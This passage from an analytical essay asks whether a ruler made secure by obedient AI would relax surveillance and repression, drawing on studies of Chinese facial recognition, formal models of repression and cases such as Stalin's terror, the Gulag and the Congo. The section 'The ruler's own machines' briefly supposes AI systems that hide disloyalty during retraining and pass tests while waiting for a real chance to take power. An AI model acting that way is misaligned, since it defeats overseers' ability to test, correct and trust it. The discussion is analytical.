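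Habryka also doubts that there are many fanatics. The essay estimates, mainly from surveys about support for violence, that 500 million to 1 billion people could be classed as ideological fanatics. Habryka objects that it defines fanatics as people who have no doubts and defend their dogma at all costs, but then counts vast numbers who do not fit that definition. He thinks most people who behave fanatically would stop if those around them pushed back. His criticism of the estimate is fair, but his point about pushback is less reassuring for a secure ruler, who can choose the people around him and dismiss any who push back.

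He also argues that fanatics are unlikely to reach the top, because a leader in a highly competitive position needs a mind that works reasonably well. Hitler, Stalin and Mao count against this claim. Althaus and his co-authors describe them as remarkably capable at gaining power, and explain that a regime can be both dogmatic and competent by allowing practical thinking in fields it needs, such as weapons research, and insisting on dogma elsewhere.

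### Would the victims suffer?

Habryka's other reason for optimism is that a ruler who wanted admirers, or opponents to defeat in battle, could have minds built for the purpose. He expects that such minds would retain little of the machinery that makes people suffer, which probably evolved for other reasons. By analogy, he says, the ideal cow for people who want meat is a mass of fat and muscle that feels nothing, because feeling adds nothing to the meat.

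This argument is most convincing for a ruler who wants applause, but it fails if he wants people to suffer. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argues that many people enjoy power over others for more than the admiration it brings, and that some enjoy having a group they are allowed to treat cruelly. A world made to please them might include people who were there only to suffer. Habryka's painless subjects wouldn't satisfy O'Brien either, because he wants to break people who could have refused.

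A further objection is that Habryka applies the argument about efficient design only to bad outcomes. He expects a ruler to fill the future with people who are really happy, though a ruler could presumably also design minds that only looked happy and felt nothing. One commenter asked why the ruler would care about the full depth of people's happiness but not of their submission. Habryka could answer that most people love somebody and want that person to be really happy, while few want anybody to be really miserable. But he would then be relying on his belief that cruel people are rare, and the argument about efficient design would add little.

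Another commenter argued that someone who loved torture would want more of it for the same reasons other people want more art, and would explore new forms of it rather than be satisfied with a few old victims. Habryka conceded that his argument about Bob does not cover such a person. He said he was writing about hatred of particular people, which he thinks is much more common than a taste for torture.

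Comparing the terror with the good a ruler does also assumes that he does a lot of good. Ruthenis suggests that a very selfish ruler might not want to create a flourishing civilisation across space. He might store most of his resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small circle of people, who would live and die at his whim. The terror would then be small in absolute terms, but there would be little happiness to weigh against it. Habryka replies that most people want children and grandchildren, and that their descendants would eventually fill the cosmos. For a population as large as today's, the case of the selfish ruler still fits the neglect view better than it fits lasting totalitarian control, because he would have no use for most of the people he ruled.

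### Is wanting domination irrational?

A ruler can be rational, in the sense of choosing suitable means to their ends, and still want domination as an end. The philosopher David Hume held an extreme form of this view. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He thought people can use reason to correct their beliefs about how to get what they want, but not to decide what to want in the first place.

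Suppose one of Smith's planters would earn 100 with free workers but earns 90 with slaves. If he gives up the 10 for the pleasure of giving orders, and that pleasure is worth 15 to him, he has made no mistake, though the arrangement is wasteful by his other aims. If he keeps slaves because he wrongly believes they are cheaper, he has made an ordinary error that a good accountant could correct.

A ruler who dominates people can make the same kind of error. An inquisitor who tortures heretics as a means of saving their souls achieves nothing he wanted if there are no souls to save. But an inquisitor who thinks heretics deserve pain may not be making this mistake. Ruthenis points out that a zealot might still want to see sinners in hell after he stops believing in God, because their punishment has become part of his idea of a just world.

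Domination may also fail to give a ruler what he wants from it. The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel argued in 1807 that a master who wants recognition cannot get it from a slave, because he does not regard the slave as someone whose opinion counts. A ruler who forces people to praise him has the same problem. In Orwell's novel, the Party solves it by breaking Winston until he sincerely loves Big Brother, the face of the regime. A ruler with advanced enough technology might do this to everyone, but he would know that he had manufactured their love, so it might mean little to him.

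If the ruler only wants the feeling of power, he could get it without controlling anyone. A commenter on Habryka's post distinguishes things we want only as long as they feel good, such as watching films, from things we want even when they don't, such as looking after our children. He thinks dominating people belongs in the first group. If he is right, a convincing simulation, with subjects who felt nothing, would serve the ruler just as well, and policing billions of real people would be wasted effort even if he cared only about his own pleasure. Habryka doubts that most people would accept pleasant feelings in place of the real thing. A simulation would not satisfy a ruler who cared whether his subjects were real.

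Some philosophers reject Hume's view and hold that aims can be irrational. Derek Parfit's example is a man who cares about his own pain except when it will happen on a future Tuesday. Wanting strangers to suffer for no further reason may be irrational in the same way. If so, we have grounds for criticising a cruel ruler, but the criticism would affect his subjects only if he cared about it. The expense that stopped Smith's corn growers probably wouldn't stop him either.

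## Do the threats to a ruler ever end?

A ruler who controls people only to keep power has a reason to continue for as long as his subjects, a rival inside the elite, a foreign state or the AI systems that serve him could take it from him. In the past, rivals inside the elite were the main danger. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16. But the evidence on AI mostly concerns subjects, because governments already use AI to watch them. Most of the statistical studies are about China.

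### Does surveillance prevent unrest?

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared unrest in Chinese prefectures with local police contracts for facial recognition. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. The police therefore seem to buy these systems in response to unrest, as the instrumental view predicts.

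It was harder to find out whether the systems worked, because the police buy most of them where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police cannot influence. When people elsewhere in China are protesting, some kinds of weather make a local protest more likely. In prefectures where the police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where they had bought more cameras as well, it was about half as large. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect. Neither did AI bought by public bodies outside the police, such as hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that the places with more police AI were simply better run. But the police still chose where to buy it, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

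*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, supports this distinction between cameras and recognition. Its authors used 8.2 million street-view images to map China's cameras and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone discouraged protest only within about 200 metres, in the most heavily watched places, and may have moved some protests a little further away. The researchers argue recognition works because the police can identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows.

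Yet Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, report that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in protests even as surveillance has deepened. In 2022, anger at pandemic lockdowns grew into the "white paper" protests, in which people openly criticised the national leadership. Surveillance can prevent some protests even while the total rises. If hard times would have raised the number from 1,000 to 2,000 and surveillance prevented a quarter of those 2,000, there would still be 1,500.

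The number of protests is also a poor measure of the danger to the ruler, because many Chinese protesters want unpaid wages or compensation for land, and a government can often satisfy them without giving up any power. On this evidence, the AI of the past decade has made protest harder but has not ended it. Neither study covers the effect of an army of machines that could defeat any crowd.

### Arrests in place of welfare

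A ruler who can identify his most determined opponents may have less reason to keep everyone else content. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu 2020) argues that dictators provide schools and pensions partly because they cannot tell radicals from moderates. Public services will not win over the radicals, but they may keep moderates from joining them. Once the police can find the radicals, arresting them costs less than providing these services.

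Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop him from travelling. About 40 prefectures completed this phase by 2005, and some 280 finished later. Xu estimates that after 2005, counties in the early group spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on public security than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than elsewhere. The shortfall in public services was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so the extra spending does not fully explain it.

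The second phase added networks of street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Xu compared these counties with others using a database of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. Once the cameras were working, a pilot county detained about 0.1 more people a year. The average for all counties was 0.13, so this nearly doubled the rate, but it amounts to only 60 or 70 more recorded prisoners a year across the 660 counties. The true number is probably higher, because the database misses some cases.

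By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have arrested most of the dissidents by then, or that the dissidents had learned to hide, but he could not test either explanation.

His results may not carry over to a very rich and secure ruler. He limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on oil or similar income, where spending on pensions leaves the ruler less money for other things. With an automated economy, a ruler could easily pay for both pensions and police. The county officials in the study were also far from secure. Their promotion depended on keeping order, which gave them reason to arrest a troublemaker who posed no danger to anyone in Beijing.

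### When calm depends on control

Technology also helps people organise. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model what happens when it makes both protest and repression cheaper. The government chooses an amount *r* of preventive repression, such as monitoring and censorship, which stops an opposition from forming with probability *S*(*r*). The opposition chooses an effort *p*, which brings the government down with probability *G*(*p*) if the repression fails. The government therefore falls with probability

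[1 − *S*(*r*)] × *G*(*p*).

In Dragu and Lupu's model, the government represses more when it expects more opposition, while the opposition makes less effort when it expects more repression. Technology that makes repression easier gives the government a direct reason to repress more. Technology that helps only the opposition has the same effect, because the government then expects more trouble and acts early. Dragu and Lupu conclude that preventive repression rises in every case, but the chance that the government loses power may rise or fall.

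A simple version shows why. Let *S*(*r*) = *r* and *G*(*p*) = *p*, and let each side's cost be half the square of its effort, divided by the level of technology *t*. The government's best choice is then *r* = *tp*, and the opposition's is *p* = *t*(1 − *r*). Solving the two equations gives these results:

| Technology *t* | Repression *r* | Opposition effort *p* | Chance that the government falls |
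|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3% |

In the last row the government is fairly safe, but only because it represses so much. If it stopped, the opposition would grow again, so the ruler could not conclude from quiet streets that he no longer needed his police.

A ruler whose safety came from an unbeatable army might have little reason to repress. Suppose even a fully organised opposition had only a hundredth of its former chance of winning. With *t* still at 3, the best level of repression would fall from 0.9 to below 0.001, because there would be almost nothing to prevent. But if *t* also rose a hundredfold, repression would return to 0.9. The ruler would then be watching nearly everyone to reduce a risk of at most 1% to about 0.03%.

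In this version, repression depends on *t* multiplied by the opposition's chance of winning if it organises. AI would lead a ruler to ease repression only if it reduced that chance faster than it reduced the cost of surveillance. If revolt became completely impossible, he would stop, because even cheap surveillance costs something. The model assumes he cares only about staying in power, so it leaves out whether he likes or dislikes controlling people.

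### What frightened people hide

AI can inherit the dictator's dilemma, in which frightened people hide what they think. If its training data contains few honest complaints, it will be bad at recognising them. The political scientist Eddie Yang used a Chinese company's real censorship model to score 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site. He found that people's self-censorship had left serious biases in such models, as Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) recounts. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that the more repression there is, the less useful information the data contains.

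Even with good data, a ruler has to decide how suspicious someone must look before the police act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this a calibration dilemma. Suppose 10,000 people in a population of a billion are plotting against the government. A sensitive system might flag 99% of the plotters and one in a thousand of everyone else. The police would catch 9,900 plotters but also harass about a million innocent people, which might turn some of them against the government. With a less sensitive system, the police might harass only 10,000 innocent people but miss 4,000 plotters. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments alternate between tightening control until it causes a backlash and abruptly loosening it, and they cite China as an example.

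More capable AI would probably reduce both kinds of error. It could compare what people say with whom they meet, what they buy and where they go, which are harder to fake for years. It could also monitor conversations without anyone knowing. In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu described experiments in which digital surveillance discouraged people from taking part in politics. He thought it could spread without much resistance because it was unobtrusive. However, a ruler cannot get the full benefit of both secrecy and deterrence. People who do not know he is listening will speak freely, but the surveillance will not deter them. If he arrests many of them for what they say, the rest will work out that someone is listening.

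A ruler might also train his AI on what people say in freer countries. This would help less if his own subjects spoke or behaved differently, and a ruler of the whole world would eventually have no freer country to learn from. He could keep records from before his rule, but they would become less useful as people changed.

Such errors would matter much less to a ruler who could defeat any uprising. He would also have less to fear from people he had wrongly punished, so he may be willing to set the system to flag a million innocent people.

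### From terror to manipulation, and back

Many recent dictators have relied less on fear than earlier ones did. In *Spin Dictators* (2022), Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman distinguish rulers who terrorise people openly from those who use propaganda and quiet censorship to appear competent and popular. They classify about 60% of the dictators who took power in the 1970s as rulers by fear and 13% as rulers by "spin", compared with under 10% and 53% of those who took power in the 2000s. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, an early model for rule by spin, held elections but used libel suits to ruin critics.

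Guriev and Treisman think rulers turned from terror to deception largely because modern economies need educated people who work creatively and have contacts abroad. Terror makes such people less productive, and news of it spreads. If machines did the creative work, this reason for restraint would be much weaker. But a ruler who no longer needed people's work or feared their anger would also have little reason to deceive them, unless he wanted them to like him.

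AI might make manipulation harder before anyone reaches that point. In *Watch Out Russia and China, AI Is a Threat*, the Center for European Policy Analysis argues that authoritarian governments depend on a single approved story and will struggle with the volume of material generative AI can produce. That problem comes from systems the ruler does not control. If every AI assistant in the country obeyed him, he could have each one give its user the version of events most likely to persuade that person.

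The move away from terror has not been permanent. After the disputed Belarusian election of 2020, police detained more than 30,000 people. In 2022, Russia made spreading "false information" about its army punishable by up to 15 years in prison. From 2017, China put very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in its western region of Xinjiang. The economist David Yang, who also worked on *AI-tocracy*, describes how China moved from ruling mainly by fear to using economic incentives and better information. He thinks it might return to ruling by fear, with better technology, if growth slows while people's hopes stay high.

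The government of Belarus turned to mass arrests when it could no longer appear popular, which would not be an emergency for a ruler who could not lose power. The repression in Xinjiang is harder to explain as an effort to keep power. The Chinese government said it was fighting terrorism and separatism after several deadly attacks, but the attackers had no chance of overthrowing the Communist Party.

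### Narrower repression or more of it

Better information can make repression either narrower or wider. Suppose a ruler punishes anyone he thinks has at least a 1% chance of being a rebel. If he knows that a village of 1,000 people has 20 rebels but not who they are, he gives everyone a 2% chance and punishes the whole village. With perfect information, he would punish only the 20 rebels. If the village had five rebels instead, he would give everyone a 0.5% chance and punish nobody, but with perfect information he would punish those five.

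Communist Bulgaria resembled the first village. According to research Xu cites, its security service replaced mass repression with surveillance and targeted arrests once it had more detailed information about people. The Chinese counties in Xu's own study are more like the second village. They had relied largely on public services to keep order, and better information led them to arrest people they would otherwise have left alone.

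Repression may also become less violent. Dragu and Lupu expect more monitoring and censorship but perhaps fewer massacres, because governments would prevent the protests that soldiers might otherwise fire on. They warn against counting this as progress for human rights.

Governments decide for themselves who counts as a rebel, whereas in the example of the villages it is clear. In one week of June 2017, a data system in southern Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, according to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to the camps and detained 706 on criminal charges. Officials there treated ordinary religious practice and contact with relatives abroad as warning signs, so they found more suspects as they learned more about people.

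The same state thus used data to find a handful of activists in most counties and to fill camps in Xinjiang. Easier access to information made both possible, but how far repression spread depended more on whom the government feared, or wanted to change, than on how much it could find out.

How much effort it takes to punish people also matters. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, Truex quotes the argument that human agents often refuse to be as inhumane as a regime wants. If obedient machines also cut that effort to a tenth, a ruler might punish the whole second village on a 0.1% suspicion, unless he had the information to pick out the five.

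### Rivals inside the elite

Forethought expects obedient AI to end a ruler's dependence on soldiers and officials. Governments already need fewer of them for some kinds of work. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of those they hired worked at desks. According to *O estado de vigilância impulsionado por IA da China* (2026), the Portuguese version of a *Journal of Democracy* article, large language models are now taking over some of the work of officers who direct police units from command centres. Xu expects digital surveillance to make dictators less dependent on the military and so reduce the risk of a coup.

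The engineers who maintained a ruler's machines could still threaten him. He could have machines do that work too, but then he would depend entirely on the machines obeying him. A longer life could also put him in danger, because an heir who knows that the ruler will never die can inherit only by removing him.

These dangers give the ruler reason to watch his family, his ministers and his engineers, but not everyone else. A rival might still look for allies among the public, as Boris Yeltsin did in Moscow when hardliners attempted a coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. Yeltsin climbed onto a tank and called for a general strike, and the coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not attack the crowds. If the army were automated, there would be no soldiers to refuse such an order, and crowds would be of little use to either the ruler or his rival.

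### Other states

Foreign intervention removed few of the leaders in Svolik's count, but other states would have strong reasons to stop a ruler who might come to dominate them. 80,000 Hours points out that NATO countries spent almost $1.2 trillion on their armed forces in 2023, and suggests that some of this could count as spending against totalitarianism. A state with a large enough lead in AI could monitor other countries' research and attack any country that began to catch up. Its ruler would not be secure until this had succeeded and removed the last foreign threat.

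Foreign enemies could also make a ruler's subjects more dangerous by smuggling weapons or uncensored AI to dissidents, or by helping an official defect. So even a ruler who feared no revolt at home might inspect luggage, block foreign websites and question anyone with relatives abroad. This reason for control would disappear if he ruled the world, and it might weaken if the major powers could make unbreakable agreements with each other.

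Even while other states exist, their disapproval seems to do little to help a ruler's people. In *Stopping state repression*, Davenport and Appel studied 239 periods of large-scale repression between 1976 and 2006. According to a University of Michigan summary, international pressure had essentially no effect on ending them.

### The ruler's own machines

AI could weaken all the other threats, but only by making the ruler depend more on AI. If AI systems run the army, the police and the power stations, a fault or a hidden aim in those systems could do more damage than any general could.

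A ruler would face a version of the dictator's dilemma with his AI systems too. If engineers retrain every system that shows signs of disloyalty, they may end up with loyal systems, or with systems that have learned to hide their disloyalty. The repeated testing that Finnveden and colleagues propose would help, and deleting a suspect system, unlike killing an official, would leave no angry relatives. But he might never be certain that a system that behaved well in tests would still do so when it had a real chance to take power.

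Controlling the population would do little to protect a ruler from his own machines unless people were likely to sabotage the machines or side with them. Even then, he would mainly need to guard data centres. Heavy surveillance might increase the danger, because he would have to give the machines more power and put them in more places.

Fear of his AI could also give a ruler a reason to loosen control. He would benefit from people who understood the systems, worked independently of one another and promptly told him when something looked wrong, and frightened people are bad at this. In 1986, Soviet operators at Chernobyl did not know that their reactor's control rods could briefly increase its power, because the authorities had not told them about an earlier warning sign. A ruler worried about his AI would want his engineers to be better informed, but he could give them more freedom without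 giving it to everyone else.

### Do rulers relax once they are safe?

Governments rarely end severe repression voluntarily. Davenport and Appel found that only democratisation regularly ended it. Their cases begin in 1976, so they exclude Khrushchev, who reduced the killing without introducing democracy. The finding also does not show that rulers were cruel for the sake of cruelty, since a government carrying out large-scale repression usually has enemies to fear.

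China under Xi Jinping fits less well with the expectation that safe rulers relax. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe tighter censorship, more mass surveillance and stronger control of civil society after he took power in 2012 than under his two predecessors. By most outward signs, the party was then richer and more powerful than ever. But its leaders may not have felt safe. They had just watched uprisings bring down several Arab governments, and Carrozza and colleagues report that social stability is still a top concern in internal directives.

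Control can also continue because nobody dismantles it. Carrozza and colleagues note that once a government has connected facial recognition to its national identity system, even a new government would find the facial recognition politically and practically difficult to remove. The agencies that run it have budgets and careers to protect. An automated police force might have no such interests, so a secure ruler could shut it down with a single order, but it would stay in place if he didn't want to give that order.

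Existing data cannot show whether a secure ruler would relax control, because no ruler in them was secure. The best test would be a ruler who became safe for reasons unrelated to watching his own people. Researchers could look for an autocracy whose main enemy collapsed without its help, for instance because a hostile neighbour changed its government or an armed movement in exile broke up. They would need to know how many people the police watched and punished before and after, and what for. A fall in arrests would not be enough to show that control had relaxed, since it could also mean, as in Xu's pilot counties, that the police had run out of dissidents or that the dissidents had learned to hide. If the police stopped monitoring ordinary people, the ruler had probably been watching them out of fear. If the police were still punishing people for jokes and prayers long after he became safe,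 he probably wanted control for some other reason.

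## Was past cruelty useful to the rulers who ordered it?

We can also judge what a secure ruler would do by asking what past rulers gained from their cruelty. If Stalin killed far more people than he needed to kill to stay in power, because he liked it or thought they deserved it, safety alone would not have stopped him.

Herd blames most of the suffering under past rulers on greed, ignorance and incompetence. A participant in cousin_it's earlier discussion argued instead that regimes are often far more brutal than any non-sadistic aim would justify.

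### How one could tell

We can compare what a cruel policy cost the ruler with what it brought him. Suppose a king spends 100 a year on guards who force villagers to mine silver worth 150. He will have no reason to continue once machines can mine it more cheaply. If the silver is worth only 60, he loses 40 a year, and something other than profit must explain the policy. He may have misread his accounts, the guards may also be preventing a rebellion, or he may want the villagers to suffer.

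If the ruler stops the cruelty when an honest treasurer shows him the loss, he had made a mistake. If he continues even though nobody is threatening to rebel, he is apparently willing to pay 40 a year for the cruelty itself. The best evidence of an intrinsic motive is therefore cruelty that continued after the ruler knew it was damaging his other aims.

Real cases are harder to classify. A policy can enrich a ruler while impoverishing his country, and officials may have their own reasons for cruelty. A ruler may also enjoy cruelty that is profitable. He might then continue it after the profits end, but nobody could tell that from his accounts while the cruelty was still profitable.

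### Stalin's terror

In 1937 and 1938, Stalin's political police, the NKVD, shot nearly 700,000 people, most of whom had done nothing against him. In *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (2007), Gregory, Schröder and Sonin argue that these killings could have been rational for a man who cared only about keeping power. They developed the argument further in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011).

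In their model, a share *α* of the population are enemies of the regime, and a revolt succeeds if that share is above a threshold *θ*. The more secure the ruler, the higher the threshold. The police label each person an enemy or not, and are right with probability *ρ*. Of the people they label as enemies, the share who really are enemies is

*q* = *ρα* / [*ρα* + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *α*)].

To bring the share of enemies down to the threshold, the ruler has to remove a fraction of the population equal to

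*m* = (*α* − *θ*) / (*q* − *θ*).

Suppose 5% of people are enemies and the ruler can survive only 3%. The number he kills then depends heavily on how good his police are:

| Accuracy of the police | Share of the population killed | Share of victims who are innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9% | 83% |
| 90% | 6.9% | 68% |
| 99% | 2.5% | 16% |

If the ruler could survive 5%, he would kill nobody. The model therefore supports the idea that a secure ruler would stop killing, and that a ruler with better information would kill fewer innocent people.

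Gregory and colleagues compare the terror of 1937 with Stalin's campaign of 1930 against the kulaks, the better-off peasants. Officials could identify kulaks fairly easily by their land and livestock. Moscow refused regional requests for higher quotas and complained when local officials punished poorer peasants by mistake. The order that began the mass killing in July 1937 named much vaguer targets, such as "socially dangerous elements". It set quotas of about 76,000 executions and allowed the regions to ask for more. The police eventually shot about 387,000 people under it. Stalin told party members that the campaign would succeed even if only 5% of those killed were real enemies.

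But his 5% makes little sense in the model. If 3% of the population were enemies, and only 5% of those killed were, Stalin would have had to kill a third of the country to reduce the enemies' share to 2%. In 1930–32 and 1937–38 together, special tribunals had about 1.5% of Soviet adults shot or sent to camps for political offences. If only 5% of these had been enemies, the enemies' share of the population would have fallen from 3% to 2.97%. Either the police were much more accurate than Stalin required, or the killing did not protect him in the way the model describes. It might have frightened the survivors into obedience, but as Gregory and colleagues point out, he would then have publicised the mass operations, and he kept them secret.

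The model is also very hard to refute. Gregory and colleagues accept Stalin's own view of who threatened him, though they say that many of his victims posed no danger even in the future. The model can therefore fit any number of deaths if we assume that Stalin imagined enough enemies. They claim only that three campaigns are consistent with the model. One, the killing of ethnic minorities such as Poles and Germans, is supposed to show what happens when victims are easy to identify. Yet of the 4,142 people the police arrested in the operation against Germans in the Perm region, only 390 were German.

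By their account, Stalin had firmer control of the party and police in 1937 than in 1930, which should have led to less killing. They suggest that worse information and growing fear of enemies outweighed his greater security. They may be right, but this counts against the expectation that a ruler becomes gentler as he becomes safer, because Stalin's sense of danger grew while his rivals were disappearing.

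Some of the killing under Stalin probably served his officials more than it served him. A local police chief who arrested too few people might be arrested himself, and officers picked some victims for their large apartments. They also tortured prisoners into naming accomplices. One interrogation in Novosibirsk produced five more suspects. If every suspect named five new people, the fifth round would bring in 3,125. A ruler with obedient machines could avoid this excess, but Stalin could have avoided much of it too, since he ended the mass operations with one decree in November 1938.

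Jörg Baberowski's history *Scorched Earth* (2012) has an epigraph from the novelist Martin Amis: "Stalin did it because Stalin liked it." Stalin gave up his usual long holiday to supervise the terror, and he had the wives of several close associates arrested. His deputy Molotov at first refused to vote for his own wife's arrest, then gave in. Gregory and colleagues see such arrests as a test of loyalty, but a man who enjoyed humiliating his associates would have ordered them too, so the arrests do not settle Stalin's motive.

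### Killing the best officers

Stalin also had at least 780 of the army's roughly 1,860 most senior officers executed. In *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, Zakharov and Sonin (2025) used biographical records to work out why. Officers were not much more likely to be purged if a superior or subordinate had been, and many former subordinates of the alleged plot's ringleader survived. If the plot had been real, officers who had served under the plotters should have been in particular danger. Zakharov and Sonin conclude that Stalin was removing men who might one day threaten him.

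Among officers of the same rank, younger men were more likely to be victims of Stalin's purge. Zakharov and Sonin take youth at a given rank as a sign of ability, because able officers rise faster. After Germany invaded in 1941, the army promoted younger officers more often, which suggests it needed the kind of men it had lost. Zakharov and Sonin call this evidence correlational, and age is a rough measure of ability. Stalin left no memoirs and most of the records are still closed, so researchers have to infer his reasons largely from whom he killed, according to Sonin (quoted in Harris School of Public Policy, 2025).

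If they are right, Stalin made a coup less likely and defeat by Germany more likely. This could have been rational for a man who feared his generals more than he feared Hitler, though he nearly lost the war as a result.

### Did the camps pay?

Millions of Stalin's prisoners worked in the Gulag, the Soviet system of forced labour camps. Gregory estimates in *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag* that they made up about 2% of the country's workforce and a fifth of its construction workers. If Stalin had imprisoned them for their labour, automation would remove the reason for the camps.

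The archives give little support to this explanation. Khlevnyuk, in *The Economy of the Gulag*, found no document in which police leaders proposed more arrests to make up for a shortage of prisoners. During the terror, the police shot many skilled workers whom the camps needed. Gregory notes that, just as the victims of the terror began to arrive, the camps' own planners were expecting the number of prisoners to fall.

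Forced labour also earned less than Soviet leaders hoped. Between 1930 and 1932, the state spent about 1,000 roubles moving and resettling each kulak household but confiscated property worth only about 560 roubles from it. More than 100,000 prisoners at a time dug the canal between the White Sea and the Baltic, but it was too shallow for most ships and ran at 44% of capacity in 1940. By 1938 the country had started and then suspended work on nearly 5,000 kilometres of railway, more than it added to the network between 1933 and 1939. Prisoners on reduced rations became too weak to work. By 1953 the camps had about one guard for every ten inmates.

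Gold is the main exception. In 1939, the accounting price for gold from the prison mines in the Far East was 6.9 roubles a gram, compared with more than 15 at civilian enterprises. But Khlevnyuk explains that the mines were using up the richest deposits. The sand they washed held 19 to 27 grams of gold per cubic metre in the late 1930s, but only about 7 after the war.

Stalin may not have known how badly the camps were doing. Prisoners and their bosses both falsified output figures, and officials began many projects without estimating their cost. This fits Herd's emphasis on ignorance, but Stalin may also have cared more about isolating enemies than about the expense, as the 440 roubles lost on each kulak household would suggest. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors abandoned several huge projects and announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners.

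### The famines

The attack on the kulaks and the forced creation of collective farms led to a famine that killed roughly six million Soviet citizens in 1932 and 1933. Mao's Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialise China rapidly, led to another famine between 1959 and 1961 that killed perhaps 30 million people, though estimates range from 15 to 45 million.

A ruler who starves people by mistake will send food when he finds out. An indifferent ruler will leave them hungry if he has another use for the grain. A ruler who wants them to die will withhold food even when he gains nothing else by it.

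The Soviet famine began partly through error, because officials based their demands for grain on harvest forecasts that proved too high. Stalin knew of widespread hunger by 1932, but the country still exported about 1.7 million tonnes of grain that year, enough to feed 8.5 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each. The exports paid for foreign machinery, so indifference to the hunger could explain them. His government cut its demands and released some food in 1933. But in January of that year it ordered the police to prevent starving peasants from leaving Ukraine and part of the North Caucasus, which is harder to explain by a need for grain. The historians Robert Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft argue that Stalin did not intend to cause the famine, while Anne Applebaum argues that he deliberately made it worse in Ukraine.

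Mao also began with bad information, because local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. But in July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about the programme's failures. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against people who shared Peng's doubts, and the worst year of the famine followed. Mao seems to have cared more about his programme and standing than about whether peasants starved, though there is little sign that he wanted them to.

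Honest AI would have helped Mao only if he had listened to it. Herd's estimate that bad management under dictatorships killed at least ten times as many people as malice looks high. The two famines killed about 36 million people. The Nazis murdered about six million Jews and starved or shot about three million Soviet prisoners of war, and executions by Stalin in 1937–38 and by the Khmer Rouge add one to two million. Even if every famine death counts as mismanagement, bad management killed three to four times as many people as malice in these cases.

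### Rubber in the Congo

Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo Free State as his private property from 1885 to 1908 and clearly profited from cruelty there. The colony's rubber exports rose from about 100 tonnes in 1890 to about 6,000 in 1901. In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Adam Hochschild reports that one company spent 1.35 francs to gather and ship a kilogram of rubber that it could sell for up to 10 francs. He also cites a conservative estimate that Leopold made 220 million francs from the colony, or more than a billion dollars in 1990s money.

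Soldiers took women hostage until their husbands brought in enough rubber. Officers worried that soldiers would waste ammunition on hunting, so they demanded a severed hand for each bullet used. Some soldiers hunted anyway and cut hands from living people to account for the bullets. Even the colony's most notorious cruelty therefore began partly as a way to keep track of ammunition. There was no early census, but historians think the population fell by millions through murder, hunger, disease and a lower birth rate.

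Leopold never visited the Congo, and he would have had little use for this violence if rubber had come from a factory. Some of the men who carried it out seem to have had other motives as well. A traveller reported that one station chief, Léon Rom, had decorated his flower bed with 21 severed heads. Rom may have meant to frighten people, but he also seems to have enjoyed a power that nobody nearby could check.

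### Genocide during a war

Profit explains very little of the German murder of the Jews. The historian Peter Hayes argues that the killing used only a small part of Germany's railway traffic and that stolen property covered the cost. But the killing deprived Germany of workers the country badly needed.

German leaders knew that killing Jews deprived them of workers they needed for the war. In November 1941, Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic states, asked officials in Berlin whether he should have Jews killed even if the army needed them as skilled workers. They replied in December that economic considerations should not count. In two days in November 1943, the SS and police shot about 43,000 Jewish prisoners at labour camps around Lublin, many of whom had been making goods for the German war effort. In 1944, with the Soviet army advancing, German and Hungarian officials deported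 about 437,000 Jews from Hungary in eight weeks. The SS kept some of them for labour but killed most as soon as they reached Auschwitz.

The Nazi leaders said they were defending Germany against a Jewish enemy. If we accepted their view of the danger, as Gregory and colleagues accept Stalin's, we would have to treat the genocide as a means of survival. The enemy was imaginary, but better information would probably not have changed their minds, since they already had plenty of evidence that Jewish families posed no threat. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told officials in 1943 that he had ordered the killing of children so that they could not grow up to take revenge. A secure ruler would not have to fear revenge, but he could still share the hatred that led to the first murders.

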